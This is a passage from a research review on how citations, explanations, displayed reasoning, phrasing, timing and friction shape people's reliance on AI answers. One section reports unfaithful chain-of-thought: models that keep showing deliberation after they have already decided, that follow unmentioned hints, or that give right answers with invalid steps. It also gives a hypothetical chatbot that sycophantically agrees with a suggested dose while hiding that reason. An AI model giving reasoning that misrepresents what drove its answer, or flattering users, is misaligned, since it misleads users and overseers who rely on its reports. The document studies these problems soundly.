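### Where the sources appear

If few people open links, a product could put the source details where people will see them without clicking. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared four ways of showing sources with a version that showed none. The collapsed list hid the sources behind a button. The hover card showed a source's title and a snippet of its text when the user moved the mouse over the citation. The footer listed all the sources under each answer, and the sidebar placed each source beside the sentence that cited it. The 394 participants used a chatbot running on Perplexity's sonar-pro model to write a short essay on a disputed policy,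 such as universal health care.

In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with 372 people but dropped the version that had no sources. This time participants watched a video on how to use the sources and had to cite at least four of them.

| Layout | Hovers over source details per person (2025) | Sources opened per person (2026) | Seconds spent reading sources (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
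| Collapsed list | 3.8 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Hover card | 5.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Footer | 26.7 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Sidebar | 24.0 | 2.6 | 52 |

The footer and sidebar produced far more hovering, but a mouse passes over large cards on its way elsewhere, so a hover is poor evidence of reading. Opening a source is better evidence, and in both experiments people opened the most sources with the collapsed list and the fewest with the hover card. In the 2025 experiment, where nobody had to cite anything, they opened an average of only 0.85 sources with the list and 0.32 with the hover card over the whole session.

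The likely reason is that a preview satisfies people, much as the argument diagram in the previous section seems to have drawn readers away from the links. In the 2026 experiment, participants with hover cards put 5.4 citations in their essays but opened only 1.2 sources, so they didn't open most of the pages they cited.

The layout had no significant effect on trust in the 2026 experiment, but it did affect the critical-thinking scores that a language model gave participants' essays. With few citations, people who had the sidebar scored lower on combining sources than people who had the collapsed list. The sidebar group's estimated scores were higher from about 22 citations per session, and participants saw about 26 on average. A sidebar may help people keep track of many sources, but a higher essay score doesn't show that they caught more of the chatbot's errors.

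In the 2025 experiment, the sidebar was the only layout associated with a significantly larger change in how far people agreed with the policy they were writing about. This is a reason for caution, although it is one result among many comparisons and needs repeating. It would fit the idea that visible sources can persuade people who haven't read them.

### Tying each claim to its evidence

A reader given a link to a 16-page paper still has to find the relevant sentence. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that uses a language model to break the source papers and the chatbot's answer into separate claims with their evidence, then pairs the claims that match. It marks claims in the answer that have no support in the papers and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out.

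Twenty-six researchers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and, for another, a simpler interface that showed the source passage when they clicked a sentence. In each task, they had about 20 minutes and used four papers and a chatbot to improve a 300-word draft about Mars exploration written by Google's Gemini.

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 without it). Reliance, measured as the similarity between the AI's draft and the final text (1 means no edits), hardly differed, averaging 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without. Participants also found PaperTrail less usable. Some complained of clutter and slow responses, and one wrote that the time limit had made them depend on the AI more.

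The similarity score is a crude measure of reliance. Correcting "36 crew members" to "50" would barely change it, while rewriting a correct paragraph in a nicer style would change it a lot. PaperTrail might have helped people fix a few important errors without affecting the average score. But the result does show that lower trust doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested a simpler way to check quotes against their sources. Their chatbot ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, and answered from 162 documents about climate storytelling, with word-for-word quotes. A program compared each quote with the document it supposedly came from and underlined close matches in green, partial matches in yellow and weak ones in red. Clicking a quote opened the document at the right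 place. Twenty-six writers, film-makers and other creative professionals worked with and without this feature.

With the feature, which underlined quotes in colour, hovers over citations rose from 3.5 to 21.4 per person. But 95% of the hovers with the feature were over the underlines, which the plain version didn't have, and total hovers over the ordinary citation numerals fell from about 90 to 30. People opened sources 2.6 times each with the feature and 1.8 times without it, a difference that could be chance. The colours did direct attention, since yellow and red quotes got 3.2 hovers each and green ones 0.9.

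Trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale with the colours, but fell with PaperTrail. This may be because about 94% of the quotes matched well enough to be green, so people mostly saw green, while PaperTrail kept showing them what the answer had missed.

Unlike the confidence scores in the previous section, which come from the model's own probabilities, the colours come from comparing the text with a document, so an invented quote gets a red line even if the model gave it a high probability. When the researchers checked all 84 yellow and red quotes by hand, 79 were wrong: 37 were invented, 36 had the wrong source and 6 were paraphrases. The other 5 were false alarms. A green line means only that the words are in the document, not that they are true or that they support the sentence around them.

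### When a citation lowers error

Those 79 quotes were 5.9% of the 1,340 that the chatbot produced. The true share of bad quotes may be higher, because the researchers didn't check the green ones. Accurate citation is harder for AI search engines, which draw on the whole web and usually paraphrase, so 5.9% is not an estimate of their error rate. Two of the nine Google answers that Li and Aral collected in 2024 had faulty references before the researchers changed anything. One answer, about how governments fight inflation, recommended higher spending and lower taxes and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

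A reader could have caught that mistake from the article's title alone. People who never click a link can still notice a contradiction on the screen. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which is about half, not two thirds. People agreed with the AI 69.7% of the time when a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

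A citation reduces error when its source contradicts a wrong answer and the reader sees the contradiction. If the source doesn't address the claim, or the reader never looks at it, the citation can only add confidence. The same is true if the model copied its mistake from the source, because readers who check will find the same mistake there. Showing the relevant passage beside the claim makes a contradiction easier to see, but the hover cards suggest that many people will then read only the passage. If the product shows a sentence that seems to support the answer but omits the qualification in the next sentence, most readers will never see that qualification.

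## Explanations and displayed reasoning

An explanation puts reasons on the screen beside the answer, whereas a source link sends the reader to an outside page. It may be highlighted words, a heat map over an X-ray or a paragraph of argument. Ideally, a bad reason alerts the user to a bad answer. For example, if a chatbot recommends a painkiller because the patient has healthy kidneys, a nurse who knows the patient has kidney disease will reject the advice. However, a language model may be able to write a fluent reason for almost any answer, and a nurse who reads one may feel reassured and stop checking the advice.

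### Reasons that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The AI was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far weaker than current ones. The researchers chose questions on which it was about as accurate as people working alone (84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT), so that each had a chance to correct the other.

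About 100 people did each version of each task. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation could be highlighting on the words that most influenced the AI. No software could yet write usable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote them, including a short supporting argument for every wrong option.

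Explanations didn't significantly raise accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the reasons for that answer. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, so accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. Few people seem to have used the reasons to check the AI. In the comments that the researchers analysed, 17 people (5% of those who had explanations) described doing so.

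The book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising participants' accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have seen the AI make obvious errors and started to ignore it.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested AI explanations on clinicians in a 2023 paper in the medical journal JAMA. As Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. On their own, they were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when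 a heat map showed which areas of the chest X-ray each prediction was based on.

The researchers also trained models to be biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps did not help them recover the lost accuracy, even when the marked areas were irrelevant to the diagnosis. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians had heat maps and 231 did not, so a large benefit would probably have shown up.

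Readers have to interpret a heat map themselves. To catch the bias, a clinician had to notice that the map marked bone instead of lung, remember that bone density falls with age, and conclude that the model was responding to the patient's age. Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the second rise could be due to chance.

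### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong answers partly because checking isn't worth the effort. They say people weigh three options, usually unconsciously: accept the AI's answer, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking the most attractive option.

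Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot to add up 40 receipts. The chatbot gets one such sum in five wrong, and a mistake the worker misses takes 30 minutes to fix later. One version of the product explains the sum in a long paragraph. Another shows each receipt with the amount outlined, next to the figure the chatbot used. Assume that checking either version catches every mistake and that correcting one immediately takes no time.

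| Option | Minutes spent now | Average minutes lost later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer | 0 | 20% × 30 = 6 | 6 |
| Add up the receipts alone | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Check the paragraph | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Check the outlined amounts | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When the explanation is a paragraph, the worker does best to skip it and accept the answer. Outlining the amounts makes checking the fastest option on average. If the worker lost 100 minutes to each missed mistake, accepting without checking would lose 20 minutes on average, and even the paragraph would be worth reading. If there were only three receipts, the worker could add them up in seconds and neither explanation would matter.

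Checking would save no time if the outlined amounts revealed only half of the mistakes, because it would take 3 minutes now and an average of 3 later, the same as accepting. If the chatbot were wrong only once in 20 sums, accepting would take 1.5 minutes on average, so even the good check would no longer save time. A more accurate model therefore gives people less reason to look for its remaining errors.

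Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line from the start to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall. The line made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions in large mazes, which take much longer to solve alone, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones.

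Directions in words ("left, up, right...") worked less well than the line, and no better than no explanation. Raising the bonus for each solved maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw that version.

These results support the account, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. A wrong path always crosses a wall, which anyone can see without special knowledge. On Bansal and colleagues' LSAT questions, a wrong answer came with an argument that someone had written to sound as good as the argument for the right answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that those arguments took too much effort to check. People who did check them may also have found nothing obviously wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing? (2026)* cites Fok and Weld's similar argument that explanations rarely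 help because they don't let people verify the answer.

A newer experiment on LSAT questions had a better result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making (2026)*, people who saw explanations from a large language model answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's prediction and 55.5% for people who saw expert explanations. The AI alone scored 60%. People who saw the language model's explanations were the most likely to agree with the AI when it was right (89.2%) and to answer correctly when it was wrong (47.5%).

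This conflicts with the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues in the previous section, in which GPT-4o's explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The difference may be due to the tasks, since an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument, but a reader can't verify population figures from a paragraph alone. Even on the LSAT, people failed to recover from more than half of the wrong predictions.

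### Reasoning text in chat products

Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of these steps instead of the original text.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions, each with an AI answer and its reasoning. The reasoning either was correct or contained a planted flaw, and it ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one expressing doubt, or neither. Some participants saw the reasoning together with the answer, others saw it after a short delay, and the rest saw it only when they pressed a button.

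Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the reasoning ended with an expression of certainty, 84% when it ended with doubt, and 91% when it ended with neither. Changing the ending from certainty to doubt thus lowered acceptance by 12 percentage points, compared with 8 for a factual error, although the ending contained no information about the question. The timing of the reasoning had no significant effect (89% when it was shown at once, 95% after a delay, and 88% on request), but with only 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

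People accepted answers with flawed reasoning less often, but this doesn't show that they avoided mistakes. In the paper's example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed reasoning places Miami in California. Someone who rejected the answer because of that flaw would have been wrong. The experiment also can't show whether displaying reasoning raises or lowers acceptance, because every group saw some.

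Palod and colleagues did include such a group. They gave high school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian entrance exam and asked them whether each AI answer was right. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, and half were wrong. The last column of the table applies the error formula from the first section to a model that is right 90% of the time.

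| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Wrong judgements with a 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 41% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 28% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 36% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 29% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 34% |

Showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The figures for full reasoning therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that displayed reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. The researchers also recommend giving arguments on both sides, which had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. But that rate was only 7 points lower than when people were shown nothing, a difference well within chance with 25 people per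 condition. If the rates did hold for a model that is right 90% of the time, the full reasoning would lead to fewer wrong judgements than the two-sided arguments.

Untidy reasoning may have served as a warning. When people rated the full reasoning as unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. When they rated it as helpful, they accepted 87% and judged 56% correctly. A product that turns the reasoning into a tidy summary could remove that warning.

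Readers also miss many flaws in displayed reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, an AI verdict and the AI's reasoning. The researchers had planted an error in most of the texts and asked every reader whether there was one. Readers reported an error in 69% of texts with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of texts that had none. Confident wording lowered detection from 47% to 41%.

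Missing steps were also the most common error in the reasoning that the researchers collected from six models, including GPT-5.2. Some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating. But the researchers had told every reader to consider whether there was an error, so people reading a chatbot's reasoning at home probably notice fewer errors.

### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

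A reader may take displayed reasoning for a record of how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning (2026)* calls reasoning faithful if it reflects the information that the model relied on. Whether reasoning is faithful does not depend on whether its argument is good or its conclusion is correct.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative (2026)* compared the point at which a model internally settled on an answer with the point at which its text reached that answer. In nine open-weight models, these points often differed. In the most common pattern, the text continued reasoning after the model had settled, so a reader would see deliberation over an answer the model had already reached. The models were small (7 to 32 billion parameters), and the researchers could only estimate when each one settled, so the results may not carry over to the largest chat products.

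Unfaithful reasoning can also leave out what decided the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability (2026)* summarizes tests in which researchers put a hint in the prompt and models often followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning. The paper cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs the steps to solve the problem. A long calculation may therefore be a better guide to how the model got its answer than a few sentences about an easy question.

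Training is part of the reason. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces (2026)* explains that developers often reward reasoning models for right final answers without directly assessing the steps. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, rewarded correct answers and the right format. A model can therefore learn to produce right answers alongside invalid steps.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a certain dose is safe for a child, and the model agrees mainly because the parent suggested that dose. The displayed reasoning discusses the child's weight but doesn't mention the suggestion. The parent may find an arithmetic mistake in the text but can't learn from it why the model agreed. Biased models like those in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment would be hard to catch for the same reason if they cited a cough and a fever but had based the diagnosis on the patient's age.

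The parent can still test the argument. If every step is true and the conclusion follows, the dose is safe, however the model arrived at it. But this means checking the facts as well as the logic, for example by looking up the recommended dose per kilogram. If a step is false, the argument fails, but the dose may still be right, as the answer about Miami was.

### When an explanation lowers error

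An explanation can help people reject a wrong answer if the answer has a flaw they can recognize and they think finding it is worth the effort. Making the explanation quick to read is not enough. In *To Believe or Not To Believe (2026)*, participants checked AI answers about documents using the full text, a few retrieved passages, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. Participants worked faster with the passages than with the full text and judged the answers about as well. The explanations were also fast, but participants relied on them too much and became less accurate. An AI explanation may repeat a mistake that a passage from the document could contradict.

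Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people checking an AI's verdicts on factual claims used the evidence less often when they had a written explanation. They consulted the evidence when the explanation seemed weak or flawed, but a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict would not prompt them to do so.

An explanation can reduce total errors without helping people spot any wrong answers, if it leads them to accept more right ones. The full reasoning may have had this effect in Palod and colleagues' experiment. For decisions such as drug doses, designers also need to know whether an explanation reduces the share of wrong answers that people accept.

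## How and when a recommendation is presented

Besides adding confidence scores, links and explanations to an answer, a product's designers have to decide how and when to present the answer itself. Suppose a hospital's model estimates that a patient has a 70% chance of falling. The nurse's screen could show "Raise the bed rails" or "High risk of falling". The message could appear before or after the nurse examines the patient, and the box that orders the rails could already be ticked. The nurse may act differently depending on these choices, even though the model's estimate is the same.

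### Instruction or description

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of phrasing on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

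One group decided without AI. The other four got advice from a language model. For two of these groups, the researchers had biased the model by training GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) on 2,000 short example sentences until it suggested the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. For the other two, the model was equally likely to suggest the police whatever the man's race or religion. Within each pair, one group read a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and the other saw a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). No flag appeared when the model favoured medical help.

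The table gives the odds that participants called the police for one kind of caller, divided by the odds for the other. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. If participants called the police on 30% of white men, for example, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 40% of African-American men.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
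| Clinicians: African-American or white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American or white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for the biased recommendation differ significantly from 1. The recommendation made people's decisions reflect the model's bias, but the flag had no detectable biasing effect. Clinical training did not clearly protect people from the recommendation's bias.

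The flags seem to have worked mainly because people ignored them. When the biased model recommended calling the police, it raised the odds that participants did so by a factor of 2.8 for clinicians and 3.8 for non-experts. Its flags made no detectable difference to either group (odds ratios of 0.87 and 0.99). Non-experts didn't clearly respond to the unbiased model's flags either (1.18), so the softer phrasing didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent (1.57). Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable.

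People lose the benefit of a good model when they ignore its advice. The researchers measured unequal treatment, not whether decisions were correct, so their results can't show whether flags would reduce errors overall. Flags and recommendations also differ in content as well as presentation. A flag identifies a risk but, unlike a recommendation, leaves the reader to connect it to an action. A missing flag is also easier to overlook than a sentence recommending medical help.

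The experiment didn't test whether a warning about the bias would have helped. It also doesn't prove that people were unbiased to begin with, because the summaries mentioned race and religion openly, which may have put participants on their guard in a way that a name or an accent would not.

### Before or after the person's own judgement

The veterinary radiologists in the first section either saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray or recorded their own diagnosis first. The tool gave a confidence figure for each of 33 possible findings and put a red triangle beside any finding that reached 60%. A finding at 59% and one at 60% contain nearly the same information, but only the second gets a triangle. Comparing such findings gives an estimate of the triangle's effect, separate from that of the model's confidence.

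| AI's confidence | Triangle | Reported by those who saw the AI at once | Reported by those who answered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

Those who answered first rarely changed a diagnosis afterwards, so their rise of 15 percentage points must come mostly from the findings themselves, which were probably a little easier to see above the threshold. The other group's rise was 28 points, and the extra 13 are a reasonable estimate of the effect of showing the triangle from the start. A regression by Fogliato and colleagues gives a gap of the same size (p < 0.01). This happened even though the instructions had cautioned both groups about the confidence figures.

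The triangle seemed to help when it was right and do harm when it was wrong, though any of the differences below could be due to chance. On findings about which experts usually agree, radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately were 96% accurate when it was right, compared with 94% for those who answered before seeing it. When it was wrong, they were 62% accurate, compared with 66%. Over all findings, the two groups were almost level, at 91% and 90%, and the AI alone reached 94%.

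Timing seems to have mattered less for urgent findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% and 65%). For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but they suggest, plausibly, that radiologists put more effort of their own into findings that could kill the animal.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice took about as long as those who saw it immediately (both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image), but the process felt slower to them. They rated the AI's contribution to their speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, while the others rated it 4.2. They also called its advice useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others, though that difference could be due to chance. Making people answer first as a safeguard may therefore result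 in a tool they don't want to use.

These radiologists changed about 5% of the diagnoses on which the AI disagreed, while participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* changed 33% of such answers. Those participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. The radiologists' expertise at their task probably explains much of the gap, but changing an answer also took them more effort. The face study's program asked participants after every answer whether they wanted to change it, while the radiologists had to go back into a list of 33 findings and reopen one.

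### Kept, deleted or boxed results

Disagreeing with an AI can also reflect badly on someone if other people will find out. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three of the sessions, the radiologists saw a result of "Normal" or "Abnormal" that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written the results themselves and made 12 of the 90 wrong.

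The AI's results were identical in all three sessions. In one, the researchers said they would keep the AI's result in the patient's file. In another, they said they would delete it. In the last, they again said they would keep it, and a box on the image outlined the suspicious area whenever the result was "Abnormal". The table covers only the 12 X-rays for which the AI's result was wrong.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "Normal" | Needless scans when the AI said "Abnormal" |
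|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Most of the harm came from the content of the AI's results, since a wrong result sharply increased the radiologists' errors however the researchers presented it. The researchers had told the radiologists that the AI's AUC was above 0.85, so the radiologists knew it was imperfect, but their errors still rose.

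Of the changes described here, keeping or deleting the result best isolates the effect of presentation, because the screen was the same and only the instructions differed. Deletion significantly reduced needless scans (p = 0.03), but the fall in missed cancers could be chance (p = 0.13). The analysis covers only five radiologists, with 40 readings of X-rays with a wrong "Abnormal" and 20 with a wrong "Normal". The drop in needless scans from 86.0% to 80.5% is therefore about two readings.

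Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people feel safer agreeing with an AI when a lawyer could later find any disagreement in the file. The effect may be stronger in a hospital than in an experiment, where nobody could sue. But deleting the AI's results would prevent investigators from finding out what it had advised.

The effect of the box is harder to interpret. The box adds content by showing the radiologist where to look. It also significantly reduced missed cancers (p = 0.04), which is odd because the AI had called those X-rays normal, so they had no box. The researchers suggest that boxes save effort on the images that have them, leaving more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

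### Search summaries and writing suggestions

Disputed questions often have no right answer, so experimenters measure how far people move towards the AI's position instead of how often they are wrong. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that stressed either benefits or harms.

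Compared with no summary, the summaries shifted attitudes towards the view they presented by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Moving the same text from the middle to the top increased the shift by 0.17 standard deviations for summaries about harms and 0.10 for those about benefits, though the second increase could be due to chance. Placement had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

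A writing assistant is more intrusive than a summary because its text appears in the middle of the user's own sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two of the three groups had an assistant that ran on a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3. A hidden prompt made it argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant continued the sentence in grey text, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key.

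People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the negative assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the positive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

Convenience explains some of this effect. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), posts shifted by 0.38 among participants who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, so copying can't easily explain the whole effect.

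In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for the rest of the explanation by replaying writing sessions to 19 people who had just used a similar assistant, also based on GPT-3. Reading a suggestion and deciding whether they agreed with it took less effort than thinking of something to say, and often interrupted that thinking. One participant called the suggestions "more like a default". Another had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". It is easy to agree with a suggestion on a question like this, since a person can agree with many arguments on both sides, and the assistant offered mainly one side.

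The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, such as mental health, the more they wrote about it, even in the text they typed themselves. This may be partly because their own writing influenced the suggestions, since the assistant continued whatever they had already begun.

The 2023 experiment compared biased suggestions with no suggestions, so it couldn't separate the effect of autocomplete from the effect of reading one-sided arguments. A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues separated the two. It appeared in Science Advances in March 2026 and covered questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*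 reports that autocomplete moved opinions more than the same arguments shown as a static list, which is good evidence that the format has an effect of its own.

Few people notice the bias in an assistant's suggestions. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of participants whose views matched the suggestions said they were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views did not match. Warnings may not help. In the follow-up, the researchers warned people about the bias before or after they wrote, and Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped". The participants interviewed by Bhat and colleagues felt in control because they could delete or edit what they had accepted, and people who feel in control have little reason to think that a warning applies to them.

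Knowing about bias may help people resist persuasion more when the persuasion is open. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in arguments about economic misconceptions when people perceived it as politically biased. This may be because people can discount what the other side says in an argument, which is harder when autocomplete makes the argument part of their own post. The two experiments differ too much in topic and method to establish this.

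### Chat or dashboard

A chatbot gives one answer to one question, while a dashboard shows many figures at once and leaves the user to find the relevant ones. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people, mostly computer science students, four tasks about a simulated factory. Two tasks involved looking up a fact, and two required a decision, such as which cutting machine wasted the most energy while idle. Each person did two of the four tasks with a commercial dashboard and the other two with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The dashboard and the chatbot used the same data.

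Chatbot users took 59% as long as dashboard users on the first look-up and 54% as long on the decision about idle machines. Times didn't clearly differ on the other two tasks. Chatbot users were significantly more accurate only on the idle-machine task. One significant result out of four is weak evidence that the chatbot makes people more accurate, though with ten people per interface on each task, the experiment could have missed large differences. Some of the chatbot's speed advantage on the first task may also reflect the time people needed to learn the dashboard.

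This comparison tested more than presentation, even though the data were the same. The chatbot searched, compared and calculated for the user, so it could introduce mistakes that weren't in the data, whereas dashboard users did these steps themselves and made their own mistakes. The SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, which compared GPT-3.5 with ordinary search, also varied both format and content at once.

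Participants were aware of the risk. Fifteen of the 20 said they would choose the chatbot when speed mattered, and three would choose the dashboard. When they needed to be confident, 18 would choose the dashboard, two would use both and nobody would choose the chatbot alone. Several explained that the dashboard let them see the underlying values. Some repeated a question to the chatbot to see whether the answer changed, which uses up some of the time saved. A few wanted both interfaces together so they could check the chatbot's answers against the dashboard.

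## Warnings, delays and making users think first

Some interfaces deliberately make an answer slower or harder to get, which designers call friction. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give. The product could put a disclaimer under every answer, delay the answer by a few seconds, or hide it behind a button. It could give a hint, such as the relevant rule, and leave the tenant to apply it to the lease. It could also show the answer only after the tenant has typed a guess. The hint belongs to the product layer because it changes the text, while the other four belong to the display layer.

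The tenant can easily ignore a disclaimer, but not a requirement to attempt an answer first. This requirement is an example of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept an answer.

### From medicine to AI

Doctors used cognitive forcing before AI assistance existed. Methods such as a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis or a rule to exclude one alternative can interrupt a hasty judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI. They argued that people rarely think through each AI explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence.

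The study's 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. Two groups saw its suggestions immediately, one of them with a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. Of three other groups, one had to click a button to see the suggestion, one had to choose a replacement before seeing it, and one had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. A sixth group had no AI.

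Overall, people in the friction groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw suggestions and reasons immediately. They still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better without AI. No group saw the AI's suggestions without reasons, so explanations may have caused part of the gap by increasing overreliance in the comparison groups.

The designs that reduced overreliance most also got the worst ratings. People found them more difficult, liked them less and trusted them less. The researchers had predicted this because most people would rather avoid the effort of thinking harder.

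### A disclaimer, highlighting and an unstated answer

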